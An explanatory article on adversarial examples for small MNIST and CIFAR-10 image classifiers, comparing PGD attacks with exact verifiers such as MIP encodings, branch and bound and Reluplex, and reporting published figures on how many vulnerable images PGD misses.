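# Adversarial examples that PGD misses: what exact verification of small networks shows

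## What do PGD and an exact verifier each tell you about a network?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier. If every pixel in a picture of a handwritten 7 changes by an amount that a person would hardly notice, a classifier that labeled the original correctly may label the altered picture a 3. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces attacks of this general kind to 1988. It credits the term "adversarial example" to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that such alterations easily fool deep networks.

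Researchers have two ways to test whether small changes to an image can fool a given network. They can attack the network, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is fast but isn't guaranteed to find a harmful change when there is one. Or they can run an exact verifier, which is much slower but either finds a harmful change or proves that none exists. On small networks, they can run both on the same images and count how often the attack misses a harmful change that the verifier finds.

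The small networks mostly classify images from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. An MNIST image is a list of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer omits the ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Exact verification relies heavily on the fact that weighted sums and ReLUs both have graphs made of straight pieces, so the scores of the whole network do too.

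### The perturbation ball and the margin

Proving anything about small changes to an image requires a definition of "small change." The perturbation ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all valid images within distance ε of it. Most of the work on small networks uses the l-infinity norm, where the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel, so the ball is shaped like a box. With ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.5 may move anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a pixel at 0.95 between 0.85 and 1, because values above 1 are not valid.

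This kind of limit is chosen partly for convenience. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that it matches real threats poorly. They defend it because it is precise enough to support measurement, and because they think a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

The margin is the score of the true class minus the score of a rival class. The network classifies an input correctly when its margin over every rival is positive. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes verification as finding, for each rival, the lowest margin anywhere in the ball. If all these minimums are positive, no perturbation in the ball changes the classification.

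So for each image, the task is to find the lowest point of a function over a box. For MNIST, the box has 784 dimensions and 2^784 (about 10^236) corners. That is too many to check, and the lowest point may not be at a corner anyway.

### How PGD searches

PGD works with the network's loss, a number that grows as the network favours the true class less. The attack tries to push the loss up by changing the image while the network stays fixed. At the current image z it computes the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would change if that pixel alone moved a little. If the loss were exactly linear, the best move under an l-infinity limit would be obvious: shift every pixel by the full allowance, upwards where its gradient entry is positive and downwards where it is negative. Only the signs matter. Doing this once is the fast gradient sign method, an older attack. The loss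 is not linear, so PGD takes a smaller step, recomputes the gradient and goes again:

z ← Π( z + α · sign(∇L(z)) )

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size, the amount by which each pixel moves. The projection Π returns the image to the ball if a step takes it outside. For the l-infinity ball, projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 1. The attack stops after a set number of steps and succeeds if the network misclassifies an image it reached.

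PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball instead of the original image, and a careful evaluation repeats the run from several random points. These repeated runs are called restarts. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) note in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* that some people also use "PGD" for the Basic Iterative Method, which they describe as starting from the original image. A PGD score therefore means little without the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts.

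PGD is a first-order attack because it uses only the first derivative of the loss, the local slope, at each point. This slope doesn't determine how the loss changes farther away.

A made-up network with a single pixel and two classes shows what can go wrong. Let its margin be

m(z) = 2z − 0.5 − 20 · max(0, z − 0.56)

and let the original pixel be 0.5 with ε = 0.1, so that the ball runs from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.5 the margin is 0.5 and the classification is correct. Moving right, the margin climbs to 0.62 at z = 0.56, then falls steeply and reaches −0.1 at z = 0.6. An adversarial example exists. But at the starting point the margin goes down to the left, so PGD from the original image moves left and ends at 0.4, where the margin is still a comfortable 0.3. Extra steps change nothing, since it is already at the edge of the ball. A random start above 0.56 would have run the other way and succeeded,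 and a fifth of the ball lies above 0.56. One random start thus fails 80% of the time, and ten independent ones all fail about 11% of the time.

### What a failed attack leaves open

When PGD succeeds on an image, it proves that the network is not robust at that image. PGD outputs a specific perturbed image, and anyone can check that it lies in the ball and that the network misclassifies it, without knowing how the attack found it.

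A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because the attack may have been too weak, and the failed run looks the same either way. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* and describe a test for weak attacks. They took networks with published defences against adversarial examples, kept all the layers except the last, and trained a new last layer so that an adversarial example was certain to exist for every image tested. Then they ran the attack from the original evaluation. For eleven of thirteen defences, the evaluation failed this test, so its earlier failure to break the defence had been poor evidence that the defence worked. The result shows that attacks can fail on many networks for reasons unrelated to robustness. It doesn't estimate how often PGD misses adversarial examples on ordinary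 small networks, because some of the defences obstruct gradients in ways that a plain ReLU network doesn't.

Restarts help, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that evaluators use them because "a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness". Strictly speaking, a thousand failed attacks are not evidence either, though they may make robustness more plausible. How much more depends on the fraction of starting points in the ball from which PGD reaches an adversarial example, which the attack does not measure.

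### What the verifier adds

A complete verifier, given enough time, returns either an adversarial example or a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the classification. This is easy for the one-pixel network. Its margin is straight on either side of 0.56, so the lowest value must be at 0.4, 0.56 or 0.6, and evaluating the margin at those three points gives the minimum, −0.1. Real networks have far too many straight pieces for this approach, so solvers use mixed-integer programming or branch and bound to rule out most of them without checking each one.

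Many verification programs are incomplete. They quickly compute a lower bound on the margin over the ball. A positive bound certifies robustness, but a negative bound is inconclusive because a robust network can also produce one. In the one-pixel case, a program that takes the worst value of each term of m separately gets 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.5, which is a valid bound but too loose to be useful. PGD has the opposite limitation because its best margin of 0.3 is only an upper bound on the true minimum. The true minimum lies between −0.5 and 0.3, so these bounds don't determine its sign.

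Exact verification is NP-complete, and in the worst case a complete verifier's running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, so in practice people set a time limit. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, normally stopped the solver after 1,200 seconds on an image. If the solver reaches the limit without finding an adversarial example or a certificate, the image is unresolved. A longer limit can settle more images, which isn't true of an incomplete verifier.

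A certificate covers only one image and the ε-ball around it, so it doesn't show that the network is robust at a slightly larger ε or to a rotation of the digit.

### From single images to error rates

Adversarial error is the share of test images that some perturbation in the ball causes the network to misclassify. Images that the network gets wrong without any perturbation count too, since the original image is itself a member of the ball. Robust accuracy is 100% minus adversarial error. (Tjeng and colleagues call it adversarial accuracy.)

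A network can also be scored without fixing ε, by measuring each image's minimum distortion, which is the distance to its nearest adversarial example. The adversarial error at radius ε is the share of images whose minimum distortion is at most ε. A verifier that determines whether a fixed ball contains an adversarial example can also find the minimum distortion by binary search on the radius. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this with Reluplex, an early complete verifier, and narrowed the interval around the answer to less than 0.001. An attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum distortion.

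PGD measures attack-found error, the share of test images that the attack shows can be misclassified. Every such image is vulnerable, and there may be others, so attack-found error is a lower bound on adversarial error. Subtracting it from 100% gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Papers use both forms, which can be confusing. Tjeng and colleagues list PGD's results as lower bounds on error, which rise as the attack gets stronger, while *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) lists attack results as upper bounds on robust accuracy, which fall. In both forms, a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

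An invented test set of 1,000 images shows how attack and verifier work together. Suppose the results are these:

| Outcome | Images | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| PGD finds an adversarial example | 100 | vulnerable |
| Only the verifier finds one | 20 | vulnerable, and PGD missed it |
| The verifier returns a certificate | 850 | robust within this ball |
| The verifier reaches its time limit | 30 | unresolved |

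At least 120 images are vulnerable and 850 are certified robust, so adversarial error is between 12% and 15%, depending on the 30 unresolved images. Robust accuracy is therefore between 85% and 88%. PGD alone gives an error of 10% and a robust accuracy of 90%, both outside these ranges.

PGD missed at least 20 vulnerable images, and could have missed as many as 50 if every unresolved image is vulnerable. That is between 17% (20 of 120) and 33% (50 of 150) of all vulnerable images. An incomplete verifier that issued the same 850 certificates but found no adversarial examples would have left 50 images neither broken nor certified. Without an adversarial example for at least one of them, that gap of five percentage points would not have shown that PGD missed anything, because all 50 images might have been robust.

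Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified image, which can change the reported numbers. Suppose the network had already misclassified 20 of PGD's 100 images before any perturbation. The attack-found error is then 100 in 1,000, or 10%, but the attack's success rate on correctly classified images is 80 in 980, or about 8.2%. If one paper reported the first figure and another the second, the difference would come only from the definition.

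### The claim that PGD is universal

PGD owes much of its reputation to a 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry and four co-authors, who used it both to attack networks and to train more resistant ones. They described their methods as "in a certain sense, universal", and proposed security against a first-order adversary as a natural and broad guarantee to aim for. They claimed, in effect, that PGD is the strongest attack that relies on first-order information, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand other gradient-based attacks too. Carlini, Katz and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, which seems right.

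PGD could be as good as any first-order attack and still miss many adversarial examples, if following the local slope doesn't lead to them. In the one-pixel network, for example, any method that starts at 0.5 and only follows the slope downhill will end up at 0.4. The word "universal" can therefore mislead readers into thinking that PGD finds an adversarial example whenever the ball contains one.

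The two claims also call for different evidence. Comparing PGD with other gradient-based attacks can test whether it is the best of them. But all of those attacks may fail on the same image, so testing whether PGD finds an adversarial example whenever one exists requires a method that can find one, or rule one out, without depending on the gradient.

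## How does a solver find the true worst-case perturbation?

Exact verifiers use the network's weights, which determine every linear piece of the margin over the whole perturbation ball, including pieces that no PGD run reaches.

Two tiny networks are enough to show how this works. Each has one input x, which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The original input is 0, so the perturbation ball has radius 1 and covers the whole range. There are only two classes, so each network has a single margin. With R for the ReLU, the margins are:

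Network A: 0.7 + 0.5x − 3.5R(x − 0.6)

Network B: 0.7 + 0.5x − 3.5R(x − 0.6) + 7R(x − 0.8)

| x | −1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Margin of B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

At x = 0, every ReLU outputs zero and both margins increase with x. PGD with small steps therefore moves left and ends at x = −1, where the margin is 0.2. The ReLUs stay off the whole way, so PGD runs identically on A and B. But A is vulnerable, because its margin is −0.2 at x = 1, while B is robust, because the 0.2 that PGD found is its true minimum.

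### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers find the true optimum quickly because any local minimum is also the global minimum. Most of the verification problem is linear: the ball is a pair of inequalities per pixel, each layer's weighted sums are linear equations, and the margin is one score minus another. The ReLUs are the only exception, and mixed-integer programming (MIP) handles them with extra variables that can only be 0 or 1.

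Let s be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, and y = max(s, 0) its output. Suppose s stays between l and u everywhere in the ball, with l below zero and u above it. Tjeng and colleagues replace the ReLU with four inequalities and a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

- y ≤ s − l(1 − a)
- y ≥ s
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≥ 0

Suppose a = 0. The last two inequalities force y to be 0, which is what a ReLU outputs when it is off. The second then requires s ≤ 0, and the first becomes y ≤ s − l, which always holds because s is never below l. Now suppose a = 1. The first two inequalities force y to equal s, so the ReLU is on. The fourth then requires s ≥ 0, and the third becomes y ≤ u, which always holds. The constraints therefore allow exactly the values that the real network can produce.

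In Network A, the sum x − 0.6 ranges from −1.6 to 0.4, so l = −1.6 and u = 0.4. With a = 0, x can't exceed 0.6 and the lowest margin is 0.2, at x = −1. With a = 1, x lies between 0.6 and 1 and the lowest margin is −0.2, at x = 1. The true minimum is the smaller of the two, −0.2.

Trying both values is easy with one ReLU, but n ReLUs have 2^n combinations. To avoid trying them all, the solver first relaxes the problem by letting a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns it into an ordinary linear program. The first inequality's limit on y falls as a grows and the third's rises. They meet at a = (s − l)/(u − l), so together they allow

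y ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of y against s, this line and the two lower limits enclose a triangle, with the two straight pieces of the ReLU as its lower sides and the new line as its top. The relaxed program allows every combination of values the real network can produce, plus some it can't, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum margin. The bound is tighter when l and u are closer together.

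*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows that the triangle is the tightest possible relaxation for a ReLU with a single input, but not for one with several. Its example applies a ReLU to x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At the corner (1, 0) the sum is −0.5 and the true output is 0, yet the relaxation allows an output of 0.25. Adding the inequality y ≤ 0.5x₂ excludes that value but no true output of the ReLU. On verification problems for MNIST networks, a few rounds of adding such inequalities could speed up Gurobi, a commercial MIP solver, by orders of magnitude.

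### Bounds on each ReLU

The encoding needs an l and a u for every ReLU before the main search starts. Interval arithmetic finds them with the least computation. The smallest value of a weighted sum is found by multiplying each positive weight by the lowest value of its input and each negative weight by the highest, then adding the results. Swapping lowest and highest gives the largest value. In the first layer this is exact for an l-infinity ball, because each pixel can change independently of the others. In later layers the inputs to a unit all depend on the same pixels. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this, so it combines extremes that can't occur together.

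Network B shows how loose this can make the bound. Taken separately, 0.5x is at least −0.5, the first ReLU outputs at most 0.4 and the second outputs at least 0, so the interval bound on the margin is 0.7 − 0.5 − 1.4 = −1.2. No input reaches this bound, because 0.5x equals −0.5 only at x = −1 and the first ReLU outputs 0.4 only at x = 1.

A linear program gives tighter bounds. The verifier writes out the relaxed constraints for all the layers up to a given unit, then minimises and maximises that unit's sum s. All the sums must come from the same input, which removes much of the slack. For Network B's margin, the bound is −0.16 instead of −1.2. But the method is much slower, because each unit may need two linear programs.

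Tjeng and colleagues use the two methods in turn, an approach they call progressive bounds tightening. They start with interval arithmetic. If it shows that u ≤ 0, the ReLU is off across the whole ball and y = 0. If it shows that l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and y = s. In either case the unit is stable, so it needs no 0/1 variable and tightening its bounds further would gain nothing. They then apply linear programming to the remaining units, which may prove some of them stable too. The ReLUs that neither method proves stable are called unstable, and only these need 0/1 variables in the MIP.

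They tested these choices by removing them one at a time, on one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. The full method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. Using linear programming for every bound raised the average to 7.8 seconds. Computing the bounds over all valid images instead of over the ball raised it to 58 seconds, not counting about an hour of one-off preparation. The largest slowdown came from replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of their two magnitudes, as several earlier MIP verifiers did. This raised the average to 4,598 seconds, or about 77 minutes. Loose bounds greatly slowed verification of this network, though the ratios may differ for others.

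The solver can use bounds on the final scores to remove rival labels in the same way. If the highest possible score for "3" is below the lowest possible score for "7", no image in the ball can be classified as a 3, and the solver can ignore that label. On the same network, this removed 6.6 labels per image on average.

### Two queries

With the encoding in place, the solver can check whether the ball contains an adversarial example, meaning an image for which some rival class scores higher than the true class. It can stop as soon as it finds one, which needn't be the image with the lowest margin, or proves that none exists. This check doesn't require finding the worst-case perturbation, because only the sign of the minimum margin matters.

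The other query is for the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The solver minimises the distance to the original image, subject to the network misclassifying the perturbed one. The l-infinity distance is a maximum of absolute values, which isn't linear, so the solver uses an extra variable d. Linear constraints require d to be at least as large as every pixel's change, upwards or downwards, and the solver minimises d. At the optimum, d is the largest change to any pixel. In Network A, the margin to the right of 0.6 is 2.8 − 3x, which reaches zero at x = 0.933. The minimum distortion is therefore 0.933, and A would be robust in a ball of radius 0.9.

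### Branch and bound

MIP solvers search through the 0/1 variables by branch and bound. Verification researchers had also built several specialised programs that looked quite different from one another. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that many of these run the same kind of search. When the question is only whether an adversarial example exists, it goes like this:

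1. Take a case from the list. At the start, the only case is the whole ball with every unstable ReLU free to be on or off.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin from the relaxation. If the bound is positive, discard the case.
3. Otherwise, run the real network at some point in the case, such as the point where the relaxed margin is lowest. If the real margin is negative, stop, because that point is an adversarial example.
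4. If neither step settles the case, pick an unstable ReLU and split the case in two, one with that ReLU off (s ≤ 0) and one with it on (s ≥ 0). Put both on the list.

If the list of cases runs out, every part of the ball has a positive lower bound, and together these bounds certify that it contains no adversarial example. The search must end because the relaxation is exact once every ReLU in a case is fixed on or off.

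On Network A, the top of the triangle limits the ReLU's output to 0.4(x + 1)/2, or 0.2(x + 1). Putting that into the margin gives

0.7 + 0.5x − 3.5 · 0.2(x + 1) = −0.2x

which is lowest at x = 1, where it is −0.2. The bound is negative, so the verifier runs the real network at x = 1 and gets −0.2 there too. It has found an adversarial example without splitting anything.

The solver needs one split for network B. The first ReLU has the same upper limit as before. The second has a positive weight, so minimising the margin pushes its output down to the lower sides of its triangle, where the relaxation and the real ReLU agree. The relaxed margin is therefore −0.2x + 7R(x − 0.8), which falls from 0.2 at x = −1 to −0.16 at x = 0.8 and then rises. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove robustness, but the real margin at x = 0.8 is 0.4, so this point isn't an adversarial example. All of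 the error comes from the first ReLU, whose output is 0.36 in the relaxation but 0.2 in the real network.

So the verifier splits on the first ReLU:

- **Off.** Now x runs from −1 to 0.6, and the second ReLU is off as well. The margin is 0.7 + 0.5x, with a minimum of 0.2 at x = −1.
- **On.** Now x runs from 0.6 to 1, and the first ReLU outputs exactly x − 0.6. The margin is 2.8 − 3x + 7R(x − 0.8), with a minimum of 0.4 at x = 0.8.

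Both minimums are positive, so B is robust, which PGD could not have proved. The verifier did not need to split on the second ReLU, even though it can be on or off in the second case.

A real network may have hundreds of unstable ReLUs, and the order in which the verifier splits on them can decide whether it finishes. Bunel and colleagues compared splitting on ReLUs with splitting the input, for example halving the range of one pixel. Input splitting did very well on small problems with few inputs. For convolutional image networks, they preferred to split on ReLUs, and they chose the next ReLU with a quick estimate instead of solving a linear program for each candidate.

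### Reluplex

The Reluplex verifier (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, *Reluplex*, 2017) puts off splitting for as long as possible. It is built on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which assigns a value to every variable and keeps correcting the ones that are out of range. Reluplex does the same, but it also lets a ReLU's recorded output disagree with its input and repairs the disagreement later.

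Suppose Reluplex is looking for an input to Network A with a margin of 0 or less. One possible run starts at x = 0, where the ReLU outputs y = 0 and the margin is 0.7. Raising y to 0.2 brings the margin down to 0, but the ReLU's input is still −0.6, so its output can't be 0.2. Reluplex repairs this by raising the ReLU's input to 0.2, which moves x to 0.8. This increases the margin's 0.5x term, so y must rise to about 0.314 to keep the margin at 0, and the ReLU's output again doesn't match its input. The next repairs move x to 0.914, 0.931 and 0.933. Each closes about six-sevenths of the remaining gap, so in exact arithmetic the run would keep getting closer to the answer without ever reaching it.

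This is why Reluplex still needs splitting. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues allowed five repairs to a ReLU before splitting it into an "on" case and an "off" case. In Network A's "on" case, y equals x − 0.6, so everything is linear and simplex finds a solution directly.

Katz et al. tested Reluplex on 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. After the solver split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often settled the rest. The running time still depended heavily on the size of the ball, probably in large part because a larger ball generally leaves more ReLUs unstable. At one test point, proving robustness took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at radius 0.1.

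Reluplex checks whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed radius, so finding the minimum distortion requires a binary search over radii. On Network A, it would find an adversarial example at radius 1, none at 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, and one at 0.9375. Ten halvings would locate the minimum to within 0.001. Each run takes a lot of computation, so Carlini, Katz and colleagues started from an adversarial example found by an ordinary attack, because a closer starting point requires fewer halvings. The MIP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues later found minimum distortions 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

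### Cheaper bounds and GPUs

Solving a linear program for every case is slow, so several verifiers use a weaker bound that takes only a few matrix multiplications. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaces the triangle with the space between two parallel lines. The upper line is the top of the triangle, and the lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. With a straight line above and below every unstable ReLU, the verifier can work through the layers and bound the margin by a linear function of the pixels, whose minimum over the ball is trivial to find. On its own this method is incomplete. On small networks it certified radii two to three times smaller than the exact minimum distortions from Reluplex, but it ran more than 10,000 times faster.

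For Network B before any split, the method shows that the margin is at least 0.5x − 0.56, which gives a lower bound of −1.06, far worse than the −0.16 from the linear program. After the same split on the first ReLU, the bounds are 0.2 for the "off" case and 0.3 for the "on" case, so B is still certified. A verifier can therefore accept poor bounds if they are quick to compute, because splitting tightens them. On harder problems it will need more splits than it would with linear programming, and whether it is faster overall depends on how many more.

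GPUs suit this trade-off because they can do the same arithmetic on many cases at once. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses fast, massively parallel incomplete verifiers to compute the bounds inside a complete one. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a verifier of this type that takes cases from the list in batches, bounds them with a mixture of line-based bounds and optimisation, and splits on hidden ReLUs. The search logic is the same as in the four steps above. If the bounds are valid and the program keeps splitting until no cases are left, the answer is as exact as a MIP solver's, apart from rounding errors.

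### Why no method is fast on every network

Better bounds and faster hardware can't remove the exponential worst case unless P = NP. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether an l-infinity ball contains an adversarial example for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. A proposed example is easy to check, but an algorithm that could always find one quickly could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Proving that a ball contains no adversarial example is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for that either.

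The link to other hard problems is easier to see in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues, which covers general linear properties of ReLU networks. They start from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas. A formula is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false terms, and the task is to make at least one term true in every clause. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU computes

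1 − R(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n only if every clause is true. So asking whether the network can output n is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and handling these takes more care. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in that part of the proof and in the argument that solutions are always easy to check, so the result stands. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, which means depth isn't the source of the difficulty.

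In the worst case, even an approximate answer is hard to compute. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n of the minimum distortion for a network with n neurons. Their theorem is for the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixels.

These results concern the hardest networks anyone could construct, and trained image classifiers may be much easier. Sälzer and Lange's analysis suggests that the difficulty lies in determining which ReLUs are on and which are off, because only a linear program remains once those are fixed. If the number of ReLUs is capped, the problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. In practice, only unstable ReLUs add to the search, because the solver doesn't have to guess whether a stable one is on or off.

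### Unstable ReLUs and solve time

Tjeng and colleagues report per-image averages for five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. In the table, "cases searched" is the number of nodes the MIP solver explored, solving one linear program at each.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels removed | Cases searched | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained with certified bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
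| Small convolutional, trained on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 750 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, trained with certified bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 46 |
| Two hidden layers, trained on PGD examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 87 | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer, trained with certified bounds | 500 | 298 | 0 | 4,641 | 312 |

The first two rows make the cleanest comparison because the networks differ only in training. The second network has four and a half times as many unstable ReLUs and takes almost forty times as long. This is partly because training with certified bounds rewards a network for having tight bounds, which tends to keep its ReLUs stable. Network size is a poorer guide to solving time than the number of unstable ReLUs. The slowest of the five networks has 500 ReLUs, while one with 48,064 takes about a seventh of the time.

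The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully explain verification time either. The large convolutional network and the one with a single hidden layer have about 300 each, but their times differ by a factor of almost seven. In the slower one, the bounds ruled out no rival labels. Tjeng and colleagues also verified a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, of which about 1,900 were unstable, in only 15 seconds per image.

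The weights also affect the solving time. In the slowest network, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero, and rescaled the rest. The number of ReLUs stayed the same, and the ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. But the average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images that reached the time limit fell from 16% to 3%.

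The work also varies widely between images, which the averages don't show. For the PGD-trained network with 546 unstable ReLUs, the solver settled at least half of the images without branching, and 90% of all images needed no more than 201 cases. The hardest 1% needed more than 20,000. About 3% of the images reached the 1,200-second limit without an answer, so solving every image exactly would take longer than 136 seconds on average.

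## How many adversarial examples did PGD miss on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks?

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their MIP verifier on the same images in eleven tests, nine on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. In every test, the verifier found adversarial examples for images on which PGD found none. In the five tests where the verifier determined whether each image had an adversarial example, PGD missed between 11% and 43% of the vulnerable images.

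The verifier also found an adversarial example for every image where PGD had found one. Subtracting PGD's error from the verifier's therefore gives the share of test images that PGD is known to have missed. Each test set has 10,000 images, so 0.01 percentage points is one image.

### Networks, hardware and attack settings

Six of the eleven tests used the same small convolutional design. A convolutional layer applies small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. This design has two such layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by an ordinary layer of 100 units. The other five tests used a larger convolutional network, two networks without convolutions, and a residual network for CIFAR-10, which has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it.

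All of these networks had some form of robust training, which tries to lower the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation ball, rather than the loss on the original images as ordinary training does. Computing the highest loss exactly at every training step would take far too long, so each method estimates it. PGD training uses the loss at the adversarial examples PGD finds, which may be too low, and certified training uses an upper bound from a relaxation, which may be too high. The relaxation was a linear program for most of the certified networks. It was a semidefinite program, a more general kind of optimisation problem, for the network with one hidden layer.

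The verifier ran on a virtual machine with eight 2.2 GHz processors and 8 GB of memory, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. For the small networks where it reached an answer on every image, the whole test set took about ten hours.

The paper doesn't give the number of steps, the step size or the number of restarts for the PGD attack in these tests. It gives PGD settings only for training, where the attack took 8 steps per image for the small convolutional network and 200 for the one with two hidden layers. In a separate analysis of missed images, Tjeng and colleagues attacked each image from a single random start, and they may have done the same here. They call PGD "a strong first-order attack", which is hard to judge without the settings. More restarts would probably have found some of the missed examples.

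### The five tests with exact answers

In the version of their study published in 2019, Tjeng and colleagues say they were the first to determine the exact adversarial error of an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. They did so for two networks at that radius and for three more at larger radii. In this table, an image is "vulnerable" if the network classifies it correctly but some perturbation within the radius causes a misclassification. The last three columns are calculated from the published percentages.

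| Network | ε | Error without perturbation | PGD error | Exact error | Vulnerable images | Missed by PGD | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 249 | 27 | 11% |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 645 | 114 | 18% |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 1,439 | 309 | 21% |
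| Small convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 2,285 | 976 | 43% |
| Two hidden layers, PGD training | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 572 | 71 | 12% |

In the first row, the exact error of 4.38% corresponds to 438 images. The network gets 189 of these wrong without any perturbation, which leaves 249 vulnerable images. The 411 images in PGD's error count include the same 189, so PGD found adversarial examples for 222 of the 249 and missed 27, or 10.8%.

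The 189 images don't belong in this calculation because PGD has nothing to find there. Including them would make the attack look better by lowering the share missed to 6% (27 of 438). The effect is larger at ε = 0.4, where the network misclassifies more than a quarter of the original digits, and including those digits would cut the share missed from 43% to 20%.

The share PGD missed rises with the radius, but these rows don't show that a larger radius is the cause. Each row is for a separate network, trained for the radius at which Tjeng and colleagues tested it, so both the weights and ε differ between rows.

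### Percentage points and shares

In the first row, PGD missed one vulnerable image in nine, although the gap is only 0.27 percentage points. The gap is a share of all 10,000 test images, and only 249 of those are vulnerable. A fairly robust network has few vulnerable images, so the gap in percentage points stays small even if PGD misses a large share of them.

At the same radius, the network with two hidden layers has a gap of 0.71 points, more than two and a half times as large. But PGD missed nearly the same share of vulnerable images, 12% against 11%. The gap is larger mainly because this network has more than twice as many vulnerable images.

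Which figure to use depends on the question. PGD gives a robust accuracy of 95.89% for the first network, and the true value is 95.62%, so the error hardly matters for estimating accuracy. But a list of the images on which the network can fail would be missing one in nine if it were compiled using PGD. For judging whether a particular image is safe after PGD has failed on it, the relevant figure is the share of vulnerable images among all those that survived the attack. That share was 27 of 9,589, or about 1 in 355, at ε = 0.1, and 976 of 6,078, or about one in six, at ε = 0.4.

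In all five tests, the exact error was closer to PGD's lower bound than to the best earlier upper bound. Before this study, the error of the small convolutional network at ε = 0.1 was known only to lie between PGD's 4.11% and an incomplete verifier's upper bound of 5.82%. The exact error is 4.38%, so PGD's misses account for 0.27 points of the 1.71-point range. The other 1.44 points are robust images that the incomplete verifier had failed to certify. At ε = 0.4, the range was 39.22% to 62.49%, and PGD's misses account for about 42% of it.

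### Tests with unresolved images

In the other six tests, the solver left some images unresolved, so the true error is known only as a range. The share that PGD missed is therefore also a range. It is again calculated from the error figures, and it excludes images that the network misclassified before any perturbation.

| Network | ε | Error without perturbation | PGD error | Verifier's bounds | Share missed |
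|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 7–8% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD training | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified training | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 28–72% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 34% |
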